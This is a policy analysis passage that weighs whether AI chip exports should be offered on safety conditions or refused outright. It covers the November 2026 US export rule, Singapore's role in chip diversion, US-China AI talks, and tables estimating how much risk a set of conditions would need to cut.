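Climate policy often serves commercial aims too. Scholz said that the G7's club should make protecting the climate "a competitive advantage, not a disadvantage", and the EU's border charge both discourages emissions and shields European steelmakers from cheaper competitors. Mixing these aims can antagonize other countries, and Menner and colleagues argued in 2021 that a border charge imposed by the EU alone would make them less willing to cooperate and could start trade conflicts.

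Buyers are more easily suspicious of an offer of chips, since the supplier's own companies compete with theirs in AI. The November 2026 rule did not ease that suspicion. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes the exemption for American cloud companies as creating a "two-tier" market. Hendrichs expects the rule to have more effect on telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their chips than on firms that rent from an American cloud provider. Whatever BIS intended, the rule gives Singaporean customers a reason to choose American companies.

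The rule also raised suspicion because it came out as Trump began a trip to China. Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, told CNA that it could give the United States a "fresh bargaining chip". If an American president ever exchanged a safety condition for a trade concession, outsiders would treat later safety conditions as negotiable.

There was also a real security problem. According to Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, most of the advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. In 2025, Nvidia booked 22 percent of its revenue there, but only 1 percent of the chips stayed for use in the country. Most of the rest may have gone to lawful buyers elsewhere, but such a large gap makes smuggling harder to detect.

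Singapore's response suggests that a state with few alternatives will cooperate whatever it thinks of the supplier's motives. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that the government said it took its reputation seriously and did not condone companies that used their links with Singapore to get round other countries' laws. The government also offered to help American officials with checks.

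Selfish motives can make a threat more believable, as they did with ozone, but they weaken the offer. If a supplier really wants to protect its own AI companies, it will still want to after the buyer has passed every required law, so the buyer has to expect another excuse for withholding chips.

Published criteria are the best protection, provided that they sometimes go against the supplier's interests. Buyers would start to believe in them when the supplier sold chips to a country that met the terms but had a promising AI company of its own, or refused them to a close military partner that fell short. The criteria would also have to cover American-owned data centres in the buyer's country. Officials could give written reasons for each refusal, so that other governments could check whether similar cases were treated the same way.

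Companies tend to look for ways around precise criteria. The November rule sets a specific limit on computing power for each data centre but counts linked data centres together, presumably so that operators can't divide one large customer among several buildings. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider challenging this method of counting. Safety criteria would be even harder to write, since a test that detects a danger in this year's models may miss it in next year's.

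Governments would also insist on an exception for national security. BIS weighs security and foreign policy in its licensing decisions, and no American administration is likely to give that up. The club could narrow the exception by requiring governments to announce each use, which would expire after a few months unless the other suppliers agreed to renew it. Buyers could then at least count how often governments used the exception and estimate r from experience.

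## Is a conditional offer safer than refusing chips outright?

Even if outsiders believe both the offer and the threat, a state that accepts the terms will have far more computing power than it could get otherwise, and its chips will be running before anyone knows whether it will keep its promises. Refusing to sell avoids that danger but leaves the state free to use the chips it gets elsewhere as it likes.

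### Control, diffusion and leverage

*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) draws on dozens of interviews with companies, officials and researchers to describe three strategies for American exports of AI technology.

| | Control | Diffusion | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the best chips | A small group of close allies | Most countries, with few restrictions | Countries that make a deal |
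| Who favours it | National security officials, and analysts who expect very powerful AI soon | Technology companies, investors, and analysts who expect slower change | Supporters of international safety standards, and diplomats who want influence |
| Why | To keep the most powerful AI in trusted hands | To establish American technology before China can supply its own | To get something in return while chips are scarce |
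| Main risk | Excluded countries turn to China | America gives up control of a decisive technology | Officials misjudge what the chips are worth |

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for control in a 2024 memo. He thought AI could transform the balance of power within a few years. If so, a large data centre in the Gulf would attract spies, and its host government might seize it, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Winter-Levy adds that selling large clusters to other countries could make AI less safe. The United States and China already have reasons to cut corners to stay ahead of each other, and a third or fourth competitor would leave everyone less time for testing.

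Supporters of diffusion expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, so they see little value in a short lead. They also warn that refusing to sell creates competitors. Britain's restrictions on textile machinery exports during the Industrial Revolution mainly deprived British companies of foreign customers. American controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign space industries grow.

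Leverage can mean two different policies. O'Keefe and Lennart Heim, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, would ask buyers only for commitments about AI, such as reporting incidents, protecting models from theft and setting up a national safety institute. Others would ask for anything the US government wants, from votes at the UN to military bases. Only the first policy would make chips a reward for safety, and the second could easily displace it, since a buyer that has already agreed to host a military base will expect its chips without having to pass a safety law as well.

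### Using chips to win over undecided states

The case for leverage is strongest with countries that are neither close American allies nor rivals, such as India, Indonesia and the Gulf states. They want advanced chips, can't yet make them, and could move closer to either Washington or Beijing. Saudi Arabia, for example, invested $400 million in the Chinese AI company Zhipu while the United States was restricting Saudi chip purchases.

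The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) recommended keeping the rule's groups of countries but giving governments a clearer way to move up. A country in the middle group could earn the same treatment as close allies by making a good enough offer. Washington could ask the Gulf states to stop investing in Chinese AI and chipmaking, and India to crack down on smuggling.

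The article also argued that a conditional offer was better than three alternatives. If the United States refused chips to nearly everyone, Japan and the Netherlands might stop helping to keep chipmaking machines from China. If it sold to everyone outside the embargoed countries, it would have nothing left to bargain with. If it negotiated separately with each country, officials would have to judge dozens of deals at once, and the deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 alone had taken months.

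Restricting countries one at a time wouldn't work well either, because smugglers would move to other countries. The article suggested they might go to India or Latin America after a crackdown in Southeast Asia. Eighteen months later, the American rule of November 2026 covered four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil.

The Carnegie Endowment advised officials not to specify exactly which reforms would get a country more access to chips, so that the officials could bargain for more. That might work for trade concessions, but a government that doesn't know whether a testing law will earn it chips will probably wait to see what else Washington wants.

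### The case for refusing

A buyer can use chips as soon as they arrive, but its safety commitments have to hold for years. A new government may drop them, or the same government may break them once it has enough chips. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) points out that American companies cannot control which models customers train on the chips they buy. Of the 103 models it counts from Chinese developers in 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware.

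Refusal is also simple. The supplier doesn't need to agree on a safety standard, send inspectors or decide whether a friendly government has cheated. It only has to keep the chips from getting through, although that is difficult.

The more ambitious argument for refusal is that it gives careful developers time. If they are well ahead, they can stop to fix a dangerous system without losing their lead. According to the CNAS estimate used earlier, the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a state limited to 30 percent of the compute it wants would need about 14 months of software progress to do what it could have done immediately with all of it. With MIRI's estimate of software progress, the delay is about 13 months.

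A year's lead could be very valuable, but only if the leader uses it for safety research. American developers could just as well spend the year building more powerful systems, and then the world would reach the danger at the same time as before, with one fewer country in the race. Refusing chips to China is much easier to defend on safety grounds if the United States also has rules that make its own developers slow down when tests go badly.

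Refusing to sell chips may also achieve less when they are scarce, because someone else buys them. If an American developer buys the chips a Gulf state would have bought, the world's total computing power stays the same. Total risk falls only if the American developer is more careful, or if fewer competitors make the race less intense.

### What refusal cannot do

An outright refusal gives a state no reason to pass a safety law or admit inspectors, because neither will get it any chips. Suppliers can require location checks and usage records for chips they sell, but not for chips that the state smuggles in or makes itself.

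*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who say that discussing AI safety with China gives Washington useful insight into Chinese advances, risks and vulnerabilities. But the United States can hold such talks without selling chips, so this is a better argument for diplomacy than for exports. Offering chips might secure access that talks alone cannot, such as visits to data centres.

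In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) accept that export controls have slowed China but think it will eventually have very powerful AI anyway. They reject the idea, which they attribute to Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, that the United States alone could have the most advanced systems. They also warn that if China's leaders came to see American AI as a threat to their rule, they might cut corners on safety or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan. On this view, the time gained by refusing chips does little good unless the two countries use it to reach an agreement.

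Refusing to sell chips also encourages a country to make its own. President Trump gave this as the drawback of selling China nothing, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). But selling chips doesn't reliably prevent it. China kept building its own chip industry after the United States allowed H200 sales, and a government that fears a future cut-off has good reason to make its own chips even while deliveries continue.

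### How strict would the terms have to be?

A conditional offer is safer than a refusal only if its terms reduce risk enough to outweigh the extra chips the state gets. Suppose, for illustration, that a state would own 100,000 chips as a member of the club but could still get 30,000 if refused. If each chip adds the same amount of risk when there are no rules, membership without rules would create more than three times as much risk as refusal. To make membership safer, the terms would have to cut the risk from each chip by more than 70 percent.

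If a state denied chips would still get a share s of the compute it would have as a member, an offer is safer than refusal only if its terms cut risk per unit of compute by more than 1 − s. Better smuggling networks strengthen the case for an offer by making refusal less effective, but they also make the state less likely to accept.

The assumption that each chip adds the same risk is doubtful. If the main danger comes from a few very large systems, doubling a state's compute could more than double the risk it poses. If the danger comes from misuse of models that run on a few hundred chips, the first chips add more risk than later ones. The table shows how much difference this makes.

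| Share of compute a refused state still gets | Required cut if the first chips matter most | Required cut if every chip matters equally | Required cut if large totals matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 90% | 99% |
| 30% | 45% | 70% | 91% |
| 50% | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 11% | 20% | 36% |

(The second column assumes that risk rises with the square root of compute, and the last that it rises with the square.)

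AI systems may also become dangerous only above a certain size. If 30,000 chips aren't enough to build a system that large, refusal removes the danger for now, and no conditional offer can do better. If 30,000 chips are already enough, refusal achieves almost nothing, and any useful rule is an improvement.

Gan's scenario of three racing labs helps show whether real terms could cut risk by 70 percent. In it, making each lab spend a quarter of its compute on safety cut the chance of catastrophe by 28 percent, and a common limit on research cut it by about 95 percent. The comparison is rough because the scenario covers a whole industry rather than one country, and its figures rest on assumptions. Still, it suggests that a modest safety standard wouldn't justify a large sale of chips to a state that could otherwise get few of them, while a well-enforced training limit might.

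The terms must cut risk by even more if the state might cheat. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that it ignores the rules from the start and keeps its chips anyway. In the original example, the terms would then have to cut risk by 78 percent when the state obeys to match refusal. With a 20 percent chance of cheating, they would have to cut it by 88 percent, and with a 30 percent chance, even perfect rules would only match refusal. Renting the chips instead of selling them would limit how much a cheating state could keep.

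Two other changes favour an offer. A refused state's share may grow as its own industry improves, so terms that looked too weak in the first year might look good in the fifth. If another developer would buy the 70,000 withheld chips and use them just as carelessly, refusal wouldn't lower the world's total risk, and an offer that cut risk even slightly would be safer.

### Are chips becoming a weaker lever?

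Both approaches depend on chips remaining important. Chatham House argued in April 2026 that AI had outgrown hardware controls, because smuggling was widespread and developers could now improve AI through better algorithms as well as more compute. It also said that countries would benefit from using smaller models widely, as well as from building the largest ones. Its main example was DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released a strong open-weight model after spending much less than its American competitors.

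Chatham House concedes that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, and evidence from 2026 suggests that these companies are still short of it. They rented so many advanced chips in data centres abroad that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the top ten importers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). If better algorithms had made up for the missing hardware, demand for those data centres would have been lower. China's foreign and commerce ministries also objected when the United States restricted this renting in November.

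Better algorithms are a weaker objection than they appear. DeepSeek's methods cut the cost of reaching a given level of capability, but a competitor with more chips can use them too and go further. They therefore help a state that is content with today's capabilities more than one that wants to catch up with the leader.

Open-weight models have a similar effect. AI Frontiers notes that most of the best ones were Chinese in late 2025, so a club of American allies could not withhold them. But a state that downloads one still needs chips to run it for millions of people.

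Smuggling and renting weaken the offer's leverage more, because they provide access to the chips themselves. Estimates of the number of American chips smuggled into China in 2024 ranged from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that in 2026 Nvidia's B300, a much more advanced chip than the H200, was found in a data centre used by China Telecom. Nvidia had told data centres that at least 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, which would still have allowed Chinese companies to rent a great deal of computing power.

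The November rule should increase this leverage if officials enforce it. But the H200, the best chip China can now buy legally, is losing value as a reward. AI Frontiers reported in December 2025 that, under Huawei's own plans, its chips would match the H200's performance no earlier than the last quarter of 2027. Huawei made an estimated 805,000 AI chips in 2025, well short of Chinese demand, and depended on imported high-bandwidth memory to make more. China may therefore want Nvidia's best chips for several more years, but an offer of second-best ones could lose its appeal within about a year.

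### China's position

China has the most at stake, and a wrong decision would be most dangerous in its case. Its public statements support cooperation on AI safety but not the kind of club O'Keefe and Belfield propose. In September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). UA.News' *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development* reports that another spokesperson, Mao Ning, told countries to avoid exclusive groups and ideological barriers.

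A club that American allies founded and later opened to China would look like an exclusive group. Robinson's UN-convened agency, in which the United States and China would negotiate from the start, fits China's stated position better. MIRI's coalition of the two countries also fits it better, though only in part. But China's statements are also good diplomacy for a country that others are trying to exclude, and they don't show that it would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

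#### The response to the H200 offer

China has bought few of the chips it could have had. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that licensed chips still weren't selling. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed a "paucity of orders" for the H200 to China's effort to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was probably many years behind, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

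China may still want American chips despite the poor response. Until November, its companies could rent better ones in Malaysia without the American tariff or the customer checks. They may also have doubted that the H200 sales would last. If orders rise now that renting is harder, that will suggest the offer was unattractive mainly because companies could rent better chips. If orders don't rise, China is probably willing to accept slower progress in return for independence, and offering chips would then be a poor way to get safety commitments from it.

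#### What the leaders agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. They discussed AI in Beijing in May without signing anything. In September, in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue on AI. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the two sides had also agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved.

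The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU did not report what these would cover or when the two governments would negotiate them. During the same trip he told other leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The two statements are compatible if he would make a deal with China but not join a wider body, which is roughly the opposite of what China says it wants.

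None of these agreements exchanged chips for safety, which is encouraging in one way because it shows that the two governments can agree on some limits without a sale. But a promise to keep humans in charge of major military operations requires little of either government, and neither has said how the other could check it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

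The US and Chinese governments could link chip access to AI safety if they wanted to. They held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent helped set up the dialogue, and his department also directed the November chip rule. But he has told reporters he expects no change in policy on Nvidia's exports, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

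Trump has suggested that he might let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to the Indonesian report *Bahas Peluang Ekspor Cip ke Tiongkok, Trump Akui Sempat Singgung Mundurnya Bos* (2026). He reasoned that Nvidia would have a newer product by then. If China can get Blackwell chips by waiting, it has less reason to accept safety rules for them.

#### A bargain over minerals

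The two countries already have one bargain that involves technology controls. Under a truce reached in 2025, the United States would hold off on new restrictions while China kept critical minerals in steady supply, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. American officials complain that rare earths are arriving too slowly, and China has threatened countermeasures over the November rule. The truce expires on 10 January 2027.

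This is a bad sign for a safety bargain. The two governments still disagree about whether China is delivering enough minerals, even though customs officers can weigh the shipments. They would find it much harder to agree on whether a secret model had passed its tests. The truce also shows that if a club refused to sell China chips, China could restrict minerals that the members' factories need. Refusal would then cost the members more than the lost chip sales.

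For now, a large sale of advanced chips to China in return for safety rules would probably increase risk. China would gain capability immediately, the United States couldn't yet verify the most important promises, and each government expects the other to break its word. The two governments could still work together on incident reporting and shared testing methods, which need no chips. If they later agreed on a training limit that both could check, the club could reward China by renting it compute to run finished models.

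### Which countries should get an offer?

The answer differs for allies, undecided states and rivals.

| | If the suppliers refuse | What terms could add | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allies | They may stop enforcing controls on others | Little, because they don't expect to lose their chips | Supply them, and agree on common rules |
| Undecided states | They look for smugglers or, later, Chinese chips | Customer checks, incident reports and limits on large training runs | Make an offer, and rent out the largest clusters |
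| Rivals | They progress more slowly for a few years, without rules | Little until both sides can check promises | Refuse the best chips, and negotiate on safety separately |

For undecided states, the choice between a conditional offer and refusal is closer than it looks. China isn't yet exporting AI chips in quantity, so a refused state might get only 10 percent of the chips it wanted. For a conditional offer to be as safe as refusal, its terms would then have to cut risk by 90 percent, far more than a testing law is likely to achieve.

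But most of these states have no frontier developer, so the main danger is that foreign developers use them as compute havens. A rule against large training runs by unregulated developers could remove most of that danger, and a country like Malaysia would lose very little, since it could still rent out chips to run finished models. A training limit is therefore the most effective condition for such states and one of the easiest for them to accept.

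The Gulf states are an exception because they want to build advanced AI themselves. AI Frontiers suggests renting countries computing power in American or allied data centres, where the provider can check customers and stop forbidden training. Renting would be the safest way to supply the Gulf states, but it would not give them what they most want, which is data centres on their own soil.
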